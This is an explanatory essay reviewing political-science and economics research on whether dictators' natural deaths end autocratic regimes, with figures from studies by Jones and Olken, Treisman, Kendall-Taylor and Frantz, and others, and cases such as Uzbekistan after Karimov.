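# Do dictators' deaths end autocratic regimes? The evidence, and what it implies for rulers kept in power by AI

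## Why a ruler's death was expected to matter, and the first measurements, 2004 to 2015

Some autocrats lose power to a coup, a revolt or an election, but others rule until they die. Since about 2004, economists and political scientists have compared countries before and after such deaths to see how much depended on the ruler. Writers on AI are interested in this question because some of them fear that life extension, or AI systems that go on pursuing a ruler's aims, could keep a tyrant in control long past a normal lifespan. They assume that death has so far been a real check on tyranny.

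A dictator, or autocrat, is the person who holds power in a country that is not a democracy, whatever his title. Deng Xiaoping counts as China's ruler until he died in 1997, although he had given up his last state post years earlier. A regime is the group in power and the rules by which it chooses leaders and governs, and it can outlive any one leader. A death in office is a ruler's death from natural causes while he is still ruling. Assassinations are treated separately because an assassin chooses when to act.

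A ruler's death in office always ends his own rule, but it may or may not end his policies or the regime. Much of the imprecise discussion of dictators' deaths comes from confusing these three outcomes.

### What can follow a dictator

According to Geddes, Wright and Frantz in *New Data Set*, one of three things happens when an autocrat loses power. The same group can stay in power under a new leader, as happened in Egypt in 1981. Islamic extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat in the hope of ending the secular regime he led, but Hosni Mubarak, an officer from Sadat's inner circle, quickly replaced him. A different group can set up a new autocracy, as clerics did in Iran after protests drove out the Shah in 1979. Or the country can move to democracy, as Tunisia did after Zine Ben Ali fled in January 2011.

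Their data cover 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Only about 45% of leadership changes brought the regime down, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. These totals combine coups, revolts, retirements and deaths, so they don't show the effect of a death alone. None of the three men in the examples died a natural death in office. The totals still provide a baseline, because the regime survived more often than not even with revolutions included. In a 2016 count of deaths in office alone, regimes also usually survived.

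It is easy to confuse the leader with the regime, and scholars have done so. Geddes and colleagues calculate that researchers who treat every change of leader as a change of regime will underestimate the stability of autocracies by about half. In Iran, for example, Ali Khamenei became Supreme Leader after Ruhollah Khomeini died in 1989, but the basic rules about who could rise to the top stayed the same.

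### The missing heir

One reason to expect a dictator's death to disrupt his regime more than other exits is the way dictators handle succession. If a ruler names a successor, ambitious officials begin to court the heir too, which gives him followers of his own, and he has a motive to take power early. So the ruler is often safer naming nobody, or promoting favourites and then dropping them. When he dies, several people have a claim to power, no procedure exists that all of them accept, and some of them command troops.

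Félix Houphouët-Boigny, who ruled Côte d'Ivoire from 1960 until he died in 1993, said of his own rule, "There is no number two, three, or four." The economists Jones and Olken opened the first draft of *Do Leaders Matter?* (2004) with this quotation. They wrote that leaders often invoke national stability to justify extending their rule, and that one might well have expected an extreme autocrat's death to bring economic chaos. It is hard to tell from anecdotes whether it does.

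### Why deaths make a good experiment

Comparing a country before and after it changes leaders is an unreliable way to measure a leader's effect, because leaders often fall as a result of how the country is doing. Coups are rarer when growth is high, and American presidents win re-election more easily in a boom. If growth recovers after a coup, the new ruler may have caused the recovery, or the slump that provoked the coup may have ended on its own.

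A fatal heart attack mostly avoids this problem. Its timing has little to do with last year's harvest or the state of the budget, so it changes the leader while leaving the country's other circumstances roughly as they were. Researchers call such an event a natural experiment because chance replaces the random assignment a scientist would otherwise use.

Jones and Olken (2005) built *Do Leaders Matter?* on this idea. They identified 1,108 leaders of 130 countries from 1945, or from independence, to 2000. Of these, 105 died in office. Jones and Olken excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because a killing may be a response to the same troubles that later affect the economy. That left 65 natural deaths and 12 accidents, mostly air crashes. Growth figures existed for 62 of these 77 deaths. The study dropped five more because another leader of the same country had died shortly before, leaving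 57.

Jones and Olken then checked whether the timing of the deaths looked random. Economic growth in the preceding year did not help predict when a leader would die. The leaders who died were about eight years older than the typical leader in power, but otherwise broadly similar. When Jones and Olken moved the comparison back five or six years, to dates when the leader was still alive, they found no unusual change in growth.

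Although the date of a death is random, the rulers still in office at eighty are those whom no rival managed to remove, so they are not a random sample of rulers. This remaining limit matters for dictators in particular.

### Growth after 57 deaths

For each death, Jones and Olken took average growth in income per head over the five years before and the five years after, leaving out the year of the death itself. The question was whether the gap between the two averages was bigger than that country's normal ups and downs would produce. Their main statistic can be written as

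J = (1/Z) × Σ [(POST − PRE)² ÷ (2σ²/T)]

Here PRE and POST are the two growth averages, T is the number of years in each (five), σ² is the ordinary yearly variance of growth in the country, and Z is the number of deaths. If leaders make no difference, J should be near 1. Because the formula squares the change, either a boom or a slump after a death raises J. A second test, which needs fewer assumptions, ranks the change around each death against the changes around other years in the same country.

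The table gives the main results from Jones and Olken. Each p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if leaders did not matter. Six of the 57 leaders fall into neither of the lower rows.

| Leaders who died | Deaths | J | p (main test) | p (rank test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57 | 1.31 | 0.057 | 0.017 |
| Autocrats | 29 | 1.62 | 0.019 | 0.040 |
| Democrats | 22 | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.106 |

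So growth shifts when autocrats die, but no shift is detectable when democratic leaders do. The result for all leaders together is borderline on one of the two tests. The result for autocrats holds up better, including when the "after" period starts one or two years later. Replacing an autocrat with one who is one standard deviation better (a typical gap between leaders) raises growth by an estimated 2.1 percentage points a year, which over a decade would leave incomes more than a fifth higher.

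The larger changes in growth were not consistently up or down. Growth rose by an average of 0.4 points a year after autocrats' deaths and fell by 0.5 after democrats' deaths, but the difference between those figures is within the noise. Some countries got a better ruler and some a worse one. Despite fears of chaos, Jones and Olken also found no unusual change in civil or foreign conflict after leaders' deaths. However, wars are rare enough that a sample of 57 cases could easily miss an effect.

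Among the autocrats, the shift was strong for the nine who governed without political parties and undetectable for the 15 who had them. This fits what would be expected of personalist regimes, in which one person holds power without a party, army or royal family strong enough to constrain him. But nine deaths is a small sample, and the most famous case in the data, Mao Zedong, does not match the pattern well because he had a very large party.

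Income per head in China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao, from the start of the data until he died in 1976, and by 5.9% a year afterwards. Mao had forced farmers into collectives and launched the Cultural Revolution, while Deng, who came to power in 1978, moved the country towards markets. Few deaths seem to have had larger consequences for policy, yet the Communist Party went on ruling. Mozambique is similar on a smaller scale. Income there shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and grew by 2.4% a year after his own foreign minister, Joaquim Chissano, took over and turned to free markets and peace talks.

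Such cases are only illustrations. *Leader Value Added*, a later World Bank paper, points out that the statistical result shows that leaders matter in general but is little evidence of how much any particular leader contributed. China might have changed course even if Mao had lived longer, or might not have done so under a different successor.

The test also detects only differences between one leader and the next, which limits what it can show about succession. If the successor closely resembles the dead ruler, J stays near 1 however powerful both of them were. When Chiang Kai-shek died in Taiwan in 1975 and his son Chiang Ching-kuo inherited power, growth barely changed. A null result after a death can mean that the ruler never mattered or that his successor was much like him.

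### The democracy result that dropped out

Economic growth is a poor guide to whether the regime survived. The 2004 draft also examined political institutions, mainly with Polity, a dataset that scores countries from −10 (fully autocratic) to +10 (fully democratic). Jones and Olken rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and compared the five years before each death with the five years after. After an autocrat's death, the democracy measures rose by roughly 10 to 15 points out of 100. The estimate on the main Polity score was 12.8 points, or about two and a half steps on the original scale, based on 49 deaths of autocrats and democratic leaders combined. Democratic leaders' deaths produced no unusual change.

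This evidence that death loosens autocracy is weaker than it looks, because the average effect on the Polity score fell from 12.8 points to 0.1 once the two economists controlled for the dead leader's age and years in power. They found two opposing effects instead, with deaths of long-serving rulers leading towards more democracy and deaths of the most autocratic rulers leading towards still more autocracy. Since the most autocratic rulers also tended to be the longest-serving, the effect towards democracy was larger on balance.

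A rise of 13 points also does not mean that a country became a democracy. By the draft's count, five countries made a large move towards democracy after an autocrat's death. Scores in other countries rose slightly, which can happen with the same people in charge, for example if an autocracy lets a few opposition candidates stand.

The 2005 version omits the result, with tests for inflation, government spending, trade and conflict but none for democracy. The draft claimed that growth improves when autocrats die, while the 2005 version reports only that it tends to rise slightly, by the 0.4 points a year given above. Jones and Olken do not explain why they left out the democracy tests, and sections can be cut before publication for many reasons, including length. Still, anyone who cites *Do Leaders Matter?* as evidence that dictators' deaths bring democracy is relying on a finding that appears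 only in the draft and that weakened there once control variables were added.

### Bullets that missed

Jones and Olken used a different design in *Hit or Miss?* (2009), comparing assassination attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004 that killed the leader with those that failed.

Assassins strike in troubled places, so comparing those countries with peaceful ones would not isolate the effect of a leader's death. Comparing successful attempts with failed ones removes much of this problem, because in both cases someone wanted the leader dead badly enough to try and got close. To keep the two groups comparable, the study covers only attempts in which the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb, and it excludes coups. NBER's *Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008), a summary of the working paper, describes one failed attempt, in which Hitler left a Munich beer hall in 1939 thirteen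 minutes before a bomb exploded there.

Jones and Olken also checked the assumption. In attacks where the weapon went off, the leader's survival was largely unrelated to the country's situation or to features of the attack, except that guns were more likely to kill than bombs.

A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the year after an autocrat was assassinated than in the year after a failed attempt. Its later changes of leader were also 19 points more likely to happen through regular, institutional means. The effects were still visible a decade or more later. Assassinations of democrats had no comparable effect on institutions.

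This 13 measures something different from the 13 in the 2004 draft. The earlier figure was the average distance that countries moved along a democracy scale, while this one is the difference in the chance that they moved toward democracy at all. The match is a coincidence and doesn't confirm either result.

The 2009 result is weaker evidence than its design would suggest, because so few attempts succeeded. Of 298 serious attempts, 59 killed the leader, and some of those leaders were democrats, so different outcomes in a handful of countries could noticeably shift the estimate. The comparison also measures the difference between successful and failed attempts, and both may have effects. A dictator who survives a bomb may use it as a reason to crush the opposition, in which case part of the 13-point difference comes from the failed attempts. NBER reports some signs of this, although a supplementary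 analysis suggested that the successful killings account for most of the difference.

*Hit or Miss?* is good evidence that removing an autocrat can open a political system, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when one dies naturally. An assassination is sudden and may embolden people who hated the ruler, whereas a dictator with cancer gives his colleagues months to agree on a successor.

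### Income waits for the ruler to go

By this point, studies had found that autocrats' deaths clearly altered policy, but their effect on institutions seemed to depend on the method used. The political scientist Treisman offered an explanation for this difference in *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* (2014), which appeared in a journal the following year. He was addressing an old debate about whether countries become democratic as they grow richer, and he concluded that they do, but mostly after the incumbent dictator has left.

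He opens with Spain, where Francisco Franco seized power in 1939 and held it until he died of old age in 1975. Income per head quadrupled in that time, and the number of telephones rose from 295,000 to 7.8 million, but the regime remained a brutal despotism. Within a few years of Franco's death, Spain had a top democracy rating.

In Treisman's explanation, reformist autocrats in richer countries tend either to democratize or to lose power quickly, so long-serving dictators are mostly the ones who resist reform and are good at it. Society grows more educated and complex under them, and the gap between society and politics widens for years without visible result, then closes quickly when the ruler goes. In poor countries the gap is smaller, and one dictator usually replaces another. Fast growth helps a ruler keep office, but the wealth it builds up makes it harder for him to hand the state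 to a son or a trusted aide.

To show that Spain was not unusual, Treisman lists the 21 dictators under whom income per head passed $6,000 (in 1990 international dollars). In the decade after they left, the Polity score rose in 16 of the 21 countries. The average rise across all 21 was 8.1 points, compared with 1.1 for nondemocracies generally.

Most of those 21 did not die in office. The group includes Hitler, and Mexican presidents whose terms ran out. Only four died of natural causes while ruling: Franco, Leonid Brezhnev, Chiang Ching-kuo and Hafez al-Assad. Their countries' scores rose over the next decade by 17, 7, 10 and 2 points, respectively. In the Soviet Union, two more general secretaries died before Mikhail Gorbachev began his reforms. Chiang had started to liberalize Taiwan before his death, and his party stayed in office until 2000. In Syria, Assad's son took over. Only in Spain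 did the regime end within a few years of the ruler's death. Franco had named Juan Carlos as his heir, but Juan Carlos then helped to dismantle the regime.

In part of his analysis, Treisman separates natural deaths from other exits because, like Jones and Olken, he needed departures that political reform could not have caused. He found 100 cases in which the leader of a nondemocracy died naturally. Ten years later, democracy scores, measured from 0 to 1, had risen by 0.19 more in countries with an income of $10,000 per head than in countries with an income of $1,000. Where no leader had died naturally, the difference was 0.10. Where the ruler stayed in place for the whole ten years, income made no difference.

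The 0.10 figure comes from a group that mixes countries whose leaders left in some other way with countries whose leaders never left. Including the latter lowers the figure, so comparing it with 0.19 does not show that death opens autocracies twice as well as other departures do. When Treisman compared ways of leaving more directly, the clearest results came after regular, peaceful handovers, with natural deaths second. Violent removals did not explain the pattern. On this evidence, the old ruler's departure is what matters, and death is one of several ways it can happen.

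His figures also measure how strongly income affects what follows a ruler's death. Neither they nor the two studies by Jones and Olken give the share of deaths after which the regime fell. Finding that share required checking, for each dictator who died in office, whether the same group was still in power afterwards.

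## The 2016 count of 79 dictators who died in office

In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) did this check for all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. Frantz had built the regime dataset with Geddes and Wright. When Kendall-Taylor and Frantz wrote, 11 of the world's 55 dictators were at least 69 years old, and many observers expected deaths in office to bring either liberalization or fighting within the elite.

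In the 2016 count, a regime was intact if the same group still held power under the same rules for governing. Under the coding rules of Geddes and colleagues, a regime can end when an opponent wins a competitive election and takes office, or when a coup, uprising or invasion replaces the government with one that follows different rules. It also ends if the ruling group rewrites the rules so that leaders come from a different set of people. A coup in which one member of the inner circle ousts another counts only as a change of leader.

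A regime can therefore survive even when its policies change drastically, as China's did after Mao. So the count does not conflict with Jones and Olken's finding that growth shifts when autocrats die.

The table compares deaths in office with all other ways autocrats left power, including coups, revolts and term limits. The figures come from Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's summary for Good Authority.

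| Outcome | After a death in office | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |
| If the regime fell by the following year: new autocracy | 70% | 54% |
| If the regime fell by the following year: democracy | 30% | 46% |

The middle column is based on only ten regime collapses (13% of 79), of which seven led to new autocracies and three to democracies. Democracy therefore followed about 4% of deaths by the next year (0.13 × 0.30), or three cases in 67 years. For other exits, the share was about 26% (0.57 × 0.46).

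After the ruler's death, 22% of personalist regimes collapsed, compared with 6% of institutionalized regimes. If these groups cover all 79 deaths, the percentages correspond to about seven collapses among 32 personalist regimes and three among 47 others. These numbers are so small that if two of the seven regimes had survived, the 22% would have been 16%. Recent coups or protests also raised the risk of trouble after a death.

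### Where the 92% figure comes from

An earlier article by the same two authors, which the website Madan republished as *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy*, gives a survival rate of 92%. The blogger Khé (2015) quoted it in *Even death cannot liberate them?* on 16 September 2015, so it came out about a year before the journal article.

Both versions count 79 deaths, but the earlier one gives the period as 1946 to 2014 and the later one as 1946 to 2012. The two periods cannot both be right if the versions use the same list, because the earlier version uses Hugo Chávez of Venezuela, who died in 2013, as an example. The figures of 92% and 87% correspond to 73 and 69 of the 79 regimes, a difference of only four cases.

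The most likely explanation is that the authors lengthened the period over which they checked whether a regime survived. In the earlier article they wrote only that the regime persisted after the death, whereas in the later one they required it to last through the following year. The reported rate of collapse after other exits also rose, from "about half of the time" to 57%, as expected with a longer period. They may also have recoded some cases. The 87% figure is better to cite because it has a stated period.

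### Why insiders close ranks

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute the high survival rate to the officials and officers who remain when the ruler dies. Over his many years in office, these people had chances to turn against him, and most did not. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz infer that they were satisfied with the positions and income the system gave them.

The ruler's death leaves those interests in place. Unlike a coup or a mass protest, a fatal illness is not a sign that part of the elite or the public has turned against the government. According to the study, as quoted in a university press release, *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), such insiders have "a strong incentive to converge" on a successor. Each of them might like the top job, but an open fight could bring down the system they all depend on, so most would do better to accept a tolerable colleague.

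A ruling party makes agreement easier because it gives the rivals somewhere to bargain. In the version on Madan, the authors credit ruling parties with keeping the regimes in Syria and Ethiopia in power after the deaths of Hafez al-Assad in 2000 and Meles Zenawi in 2012. They also argue that the old insiders then restrain the new ruler. Bashar al-Assad began his presidency by releasing political prisoners and widening access to the Internet, but influential figures from his father's regime obstructed the reforms.

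This explanation assumes that officials obey because they support the regime, but they may obey because they fear the ruler's secret police, in which case his death removes their reason for loyalty. Even insiders who all want a quick agreement may disagree about who should succeed him. Carnegie's *Heirless in Tashkent*, published as Uzbekistan's president lay dying, describes two ways a succession can go. The ruling bureaucracy often sets aside its quarrels and unites to save itself, but if the struggle becomes public, the rivals may need popular support and loosen controls to win it. The 2016 count indicates that the first outcome is much more common, but not whether insiders unite because they are content or because they fear one another.

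### Uzbekistan after Karimov

Islam Karimov had run Uzbekistan for 27 years, since before its independence from the Soviet Union, and had named no heir. When the government announced his death on 2 September 2016, the three obvious candidates to succeed him were Prime Minister Shavkat Mirziyoyev, Finance Minister Rustam Azimov and the head of the security service, Rustam Inoyatov. Bologov (2016) reported that analysts were predicting a surge of Islamic fundamentalism, confrontation between political clans and even civil war.

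The insiders settled the succession in six days. Under the constitution, the chairman of the Senate, Nigmatulla Yuldashev, should have served as acting president for three months. But when parliament met on 8 September, Yuldashev proposed Mirziyoyev for the post, according to Pannier's *After 10 years of Mirziyoyev*. Foley's *A Flurry of Succession Planning Follows an Autocrat's Death in Eurasia* recounts that Yuldashev argued Mirziyoyev had more experience. Mirziyoyev promised to continue Karimov's security policies and resistance to foreign alliances. The Jamestown Foundation's *Uzbekistan's Succession* mentions a belief at the time that the three candidates were sharing power. Malashenko (2016) explained the quick transfer much as Kendall-Taylor and Frantz did, saying that the elite wanted to preserve a system that secured its own well-being.

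The agreement did not last. Six months after Karimov's death, Mirziyoyev and Inoyatov were in conflict, as Bologov reported in *The Power Struggle Dividing Uzbekistan's Leadership* (2017). By September 2017, Mirziyoyev had radically reshuffled the leadership and relied on relatives, former exiles and a new group of technocrats, according to Sattarov (2017). Insiders who choose a successor to protect their own positions can't be sure that he will keep them on.

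Kendall-Taylor and Frantz judged the political system still intact two months after Karimov's death. The later reshuffle does not clearly meet the coding rules for a new regime, because an insider took over and then replaced other insiders. Pannier writes that Karimov left Uzbekistan isolated and economically stagnant, and that the country is different under Mirziyoyev, though some of Karimov's influence remains. Alimzhanov (2026) reports in *Saida Mirziyoyeva’s Political Rise Continues* that the ruling party elected the president's eldest daughter, Saida Mirziyoyeva, as its leader on 4 December 2026. Karimov's death made room for some new policies, but power stayed within a small circle.

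### Why coups and revolts are a poor yardstick

Much of the gap between 87% and 43% follows from the definitions, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that a dictator's death does his regime little harm. A successful revolution removes the ruler and the regime together, as do an opposition victory in a competitive election and many coups. The "other exits" column includes all of these, so many of its cases were themselves regime collapses.

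The figures for coups have a similar flaw. A coup took place in the same year as 32% of the other exits, but in many of those cases the coup was how the ruler lost power. The rate for natural deaths is therefore unlikely to be close to 32%.

The gap in regime survival is 44 percentage points both one year and five years after the dictator's exit, so it opens within the first year. The difference is smaller among regimes that survived that year. Over the next four years, about 13% of them fell if the dictator had died in office, compared with about 26% if the dictator had left another way.

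Part of that remaining difference probably existed before the ruler left. Dictators who died in office had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for those who left in other ways. The median autocratic regime in Geddes and colleagues' data lasts 14 years under all its leaders combined. A ruler who has lasted longer than most regimes do has usually built a durable system of rule around himself. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz 2022) cites a related finding by the political scientist Milan Svolik that insiders become less likely to remove a ruler the longer he stays.

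The two authors recognized in their earlier article that the methods that keep a dictator in office until he dies also make his regime more resilient afterwards. This weakens the conclusion that death is "a remarkably unremarkable event". If natural deaths occur mostly in strong regimes, a high survival rate may reflect that strength, even if the deaths damaged the regimes.

### Comparing a death with an ordinary year

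A fairer test would compare a year in which a ruler dies with a similar year in which he lives. The data of Geddes and colleagues allow a rough version of this. The 280 regimes span 4,587 country-years, a country-year being one country under autocratic rule for one year. In 2010, 54 of the regimes were still in power, so 226 had ended. The ordinary breakdown rate is therefore

226 ÷ 4,587 ≈ 0.049

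or about 5% a year. This is the average hazard, the chance that a regime still in power falls in a given year.

The 13% breakdown rate after deaths covers more than one year. It runs from the death to some point in the following calendar year, which could be almost two years later. If the hazard h stays constant, the chance that a regime falls within n years is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

With h at 4.9%, that gives 5% over one year, 10% over two and 22% over five.

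So among 79 ordinary regimes, between four and eight would have fallen over the same period, depending on its exact length. Ten fell after the 79 deaths. If eight were expected, ten or more would fall by chance about one time in five, so the difference could easily be luck. If four were expected, ten or more would fall by chance less than one time in a hundred.

Five years after a ruler's death, the difference has nearly vanished, with 24% of regimes gone compared with an expected 22%. This may be because a death puts a regime in extra danger for a short time, and the regimes that survive it are then slightly safer than average.

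A natural death seems to be the safest way for a regime to lose its leader, compared with coups and revolts, but it seems to add some risk compared with an ordinary year. The ordinary year is the relevant comparison for predicting what would happen if rulers stopped dying, because a ruler who doesn't die in a given year usually stays in power.

The same comparison gives no sign that rulers' deaths lead to democracy. Fewer than half of all autocratic breakdowns since 1946 did, so an average autocracy has a little over a 2% chance of becoming a democracy each year, or between 4% and 5% over two years. After a ruler's death, the figure was about 4%, based on three transitions to democracy.

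### Why this is still not a causal estimate

The average breakdown rate across all autocracies may be the wrong baseline for regimes whose rulers die of old age. Geddes and colleagues found yearly breakdown rates ranging from about 2% in monarchies to about 13% in military regimes. If the regimes in the 2016 count normally broke down at the monarchies' rate, only 4% of them would have fallen in two years, and the observed two-year rate of 13% would mean that a death roughly triples the risk. If they were more fragile than average, a death might not raise the risk at all. Their rulers' long tenures suggest that they were sturdier, so comparing them with the average probably understates the effect of a death, by an unknown amount.

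Counting from the date of death also misses what happens when people expect a ruler to die soon. In 2016 Kendall-Taylor and Frantz named Zimbabwe as a country at elevated risk of instability if Robert Mugabe, then 92, died in office. The army removed him in 2017. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz later attributed this to the belief that he was trying to install his wife, Grace, as his successor. His advanced age had made the succession urgent, but a count of deaths in office would leave him out because he fell in a coup. If the prospect of a ruler's death often leads insiders to act early, such counts understate the political effect of mortality.

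A regime may also survive a ruler's slow death from illness when a sudden death would have brought it down. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to compare rulers who died in a given year with rulers of similar age and tenure, in similar regimes, who lived.

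## Which deaths bring change, and what kind: research since 2016 and Iran in 2026

Autocrats had a ruling party 87% of the time between 1946 and 2008 and a legislature 85% of the time, as Meng points out in *Constraining Dictatorship*. Since most dictatorships have both, merely having them probably doesn't explain why some regimes survive a ruler's death and why personalist regimes were the most likely to collapse in the 2016 count. Meng's comparison of two African countries suggests a more specific explanation.

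### Guinea and Tanzania

After independence, Guinea and Tanzania were both single-party states with a founding president, a working assembly and regular elections. In 1984 Guinea's president, Ahmed Sékou Touré, died abroad after needing emergency heart surgery. Before his colleagues could agree on a successor, the army under Colonel Lansana Conté seized power, disbanded the party, dissolved the assembly and abolished the constitution. Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, retired in 1985. His chosen successor, Ali Hassan Mwinyi, replaced him, and the party stayed in power.

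Meng attributes the difference to rules and appointments that gave other Tanzanian politicians some power of their own. Tanzania's constitution limits presidents to two terms and makes the vice president the successor if the president dies. Presidents have rarely changed their vice presidents, so the successor is usually obvious. Guinea's constitution had no term limits and no clear succession procedure. Sékou Touré went without a prime minister or a defence minister for more than half of his rule, and his defence ministers lasted less than three years on average.

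On this view, a succession rule works only if the person it names has enough resources and followers to enforce it. But dictators have reason to fear an heir with that much power. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan handed the presidency to a chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, in 2019 and kept real power as chairman of the Security Council. When protests broke out in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested some of his allies.

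The contrast is flawed as evidence about deaths, because Nyerere retired on his own schedule and Sékou Touré died suddenly. Two later deaths in office allow a closer comparison. Tanzania's president John Magufuli died in March 2021, and his vice president, Samia Suluhu Hassan, took over within days. In Guinea, Conté ruled until he died in December 2008, and army officers staged another coup within hours. These deaths fit Meng's argument, but they come from only two countries. Rulers may also accept limits mainly where other politicians are already strong, in which case the constitution reflects the balance of power more than it creates it.

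Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, writing for Good Authority, also stress established ways of choosing a successor, including a politically active army. But this depends on which side the army supports. In Guinea, officers used the vacancy to remove the ruling party.

### Loyalty to a dying ruler

Insiders can act before a ruler dies. In *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018) argue that a ruler becomes easier to overthrow once his supporters expect him to die, because he can no longer promise them future rewards.

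Their theory uses two quantities. S is the number of people with at least a nominal say in who leads, and W is the number whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In most dictatorships W is small, so the ruler can reward each supporter generously. A well-established ruler has already dropped the people he distrusts, and those who remain can expect to keep their places. A new ruler would reshuffle, and the theory puts a supporter's chance of surviving the reshuffle at W/S. If h is the chance that the present ruler lives through the next period, a loyal supporter keeps his place with probability

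h + (1 − h) × W/S

Subtracting W/S, the chance he would have under a challenger, gives the advantage of staying loyal:

h × (1 − W/S)

Suppose a ruler needs 100 supporters out of a possible 1,000. While he is healthy, loyalty raises a supporter's chance of keeping his place by 90 percentage points. If the ruler has an even chance of dying, the advantage falls to 45 points, and if he is certain to die, it disappears. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite as examples the Shah of Iran in 1979 and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986, both chronically ill when their regimes' supporters failed to stop mass protests.

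To test the theory, they used obituaries to find the causes of death of leaders who died within ten years of leaving office. They separated chronic illnesses such as cancer, which close advisers would probably have noticed, from other natural causes. Their main analysis covers 1,473 leaders, including democratic ones, of whom 1,220 left office through domestic means, including defeat by rivals, voters or revolts. It does not count a death in office as a removal.

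In the year a leader would die of a chronic illness, his risk of removal was nearly four times that of a healthy leader. For leaders who would die of other natural causes, the risk was about two and a half times as high. The model is built so that the effect is smaller the further away death is, and its estimates imply that in the year before a death from chronic illness, the risk is nearly double that of a healthy leader.

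Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that illness is especially dangerous for autocrats, but their figures give this little support. When they let the effect vary with coalition size, approaching death from chronic illness multiplies the risk by an estimated 4.1 or so for leaders with the smallest coalitions and about 3.3 for those with the largest. The difference is far smaller than the margin of error.

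The evidence on coups and revolts is also weaker than the fourfold figure suggests. A leader one year from death by chronic illness was about 70% more likely to lose power in a coup or revolt, but that estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result for regular departures is similar in size and statistically clearer, but these departures include retirements, so a leader who resigned because of illness could count as having lost power even if all his supporters were loyal.

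Inferring earlier illness from the date of death creates another problem. A ruler who falls from power and dies in exile two years later counts as having been close to death when he fell, even if losing power shortened his life. But Bueno de Mesquita and Smith treat leaders who died violently as having been healthy, which probably hides some cases in which illness encouraged a coup.

The study found no sign in economic growth that sick rulers also fall because they govern badly. Growth was about two percentage points higher than otherwise expected in the year a leader died of chronic illness. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith think this is because rulers spend more to keep their supporters.

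Old age is a weaker signal than a diagnosis. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated that ten more years of age raised a leader's overall risk of removal by about 20%, and the risk of removal by coup or revolt by about 60%. Frantz told VOA Learning English that she and Kendall-Taylor had not found overthrows to be more likely when a ruler was old. The two results may be compatible. Old dictators have usually been in power for a long time, which tends to make them safer, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and Smith separated the effect of age from that of time in office.

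### Opponents who can wait

Outside the ruling circle, a ruler's approaching death may discourage rebellion. Magni Berton and Panel (2018), in *Alternation through Death*, studied 160 countries from 1960 to 2008 and found that violent rebellion was less likely under older dictators, but that a leader's age made no such difference in democracies. They reason that people who hate an 80-year-old ruler can expect him to be gone soon, while those under a 40-year-old may see rebellion as their only chance of change.

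An earlier version of the research, *Elderhood and compliance* (Magni Berton and Panel, 2014), used a different sample, which covers 149 countries from 1946 to 2001 and includes 171 outbreaks of civil conflict over control of the central government. In autocracies without a single ruling party, a military government or a monarchy, each extra year of the ruler's age reduced the odds of an outbreak by about 5%. At that rate, a ruler ten years older would face odds about 42% lower. In a model that pooled all types of country, the reduction in these autocracies was about 3% a year.

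The analysis accounts for how long the ruler has been in office, and the result also held when Magni Berton and Panel compared each country with itself over time. They found no clear effect of age in military or single-party regimes, where opponents can hope for a new leader without waiting for the ruler to die. In monarchies the risk rose with age, but only six of the conflicts began in monarchies, which is too few to conclude much.

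The data record when conflicts began but not why opponents held back. Waiting is also an odd strategy if regimes usually survive the ruler's death. It makes more sense in the weakly institutionalized autocracies where the effect appears, because those resemble the personalist regimes that collapsed most often in the 2016 count. Waiting might also make sense to an opponent who would settle for a less brutal ruler from the same regime.

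Some of the violence may only be postponed. In the same weakly institutionalized autocracies, the odds that a conflict would start were about five times higher in years when the leader changed. That figure includes leaders whom rebels or soldiers drove out, so it is weak evidence about natural deaths. Jones and Olken found no unusual rise in conflict after natural deaths.

An ageing ruler may also change the political system himself. Tanaka (2018), in *Aging gracefully*, argues that older dictators are more likely to hold competitive elections. Insiders expect less from supporting a ruler who has little time left, and an election can reduce the uncertainty about what comes next. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, propose that a ruler liberalizes if he fears a popular uprising more than a coup, and tightens control if the coup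 worries him more. Since failing health can raise both dangers, it could push him either way.

These questions matter more as dictators get older. Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that dictators' average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He attributes the rise mainly to medical advances and to dictators getting better at keeping power, rather than to their taking power later in life. He also links dictators' ageing to slower growth, more repression and more international conflict. If he and Magni Berton and Panel are both right, an old dictator's opponents are less likely to take up arms, but the country suffers in these other ways.

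### Thaws under the same regime

In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz looked at what happens when a dictator who has ruled for at least 20 years leaves office. They used data on 181 leaders of 123 autocratic regimes between 1992 and 2019, leaving out monarchies. In the year after such a ruler left by any route, the same regime was still in power in 45% of cases, a new autocracy had replaced it in 31%, and the country had become a democracy in 24%. When rulers left after less than 20 years, democracy followed in 48% of cases.

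| Rulers in power for 20 years or more | Share of exits that were deaths in office | Exits followed by democracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 31% | 24% |
| Personalist | 40% | 20% |
| Personalist, aged 65 or over | 50% | 8% |

So the dictators most likely to die in office are the least likely to be followed by a democracy. Long personal rule tends to weaken the courts, parties and civil society that a democracy needs. But few dictators last 20 years, and the bottom row covers only some of those who do, so the 8% may represent just one or two countries.

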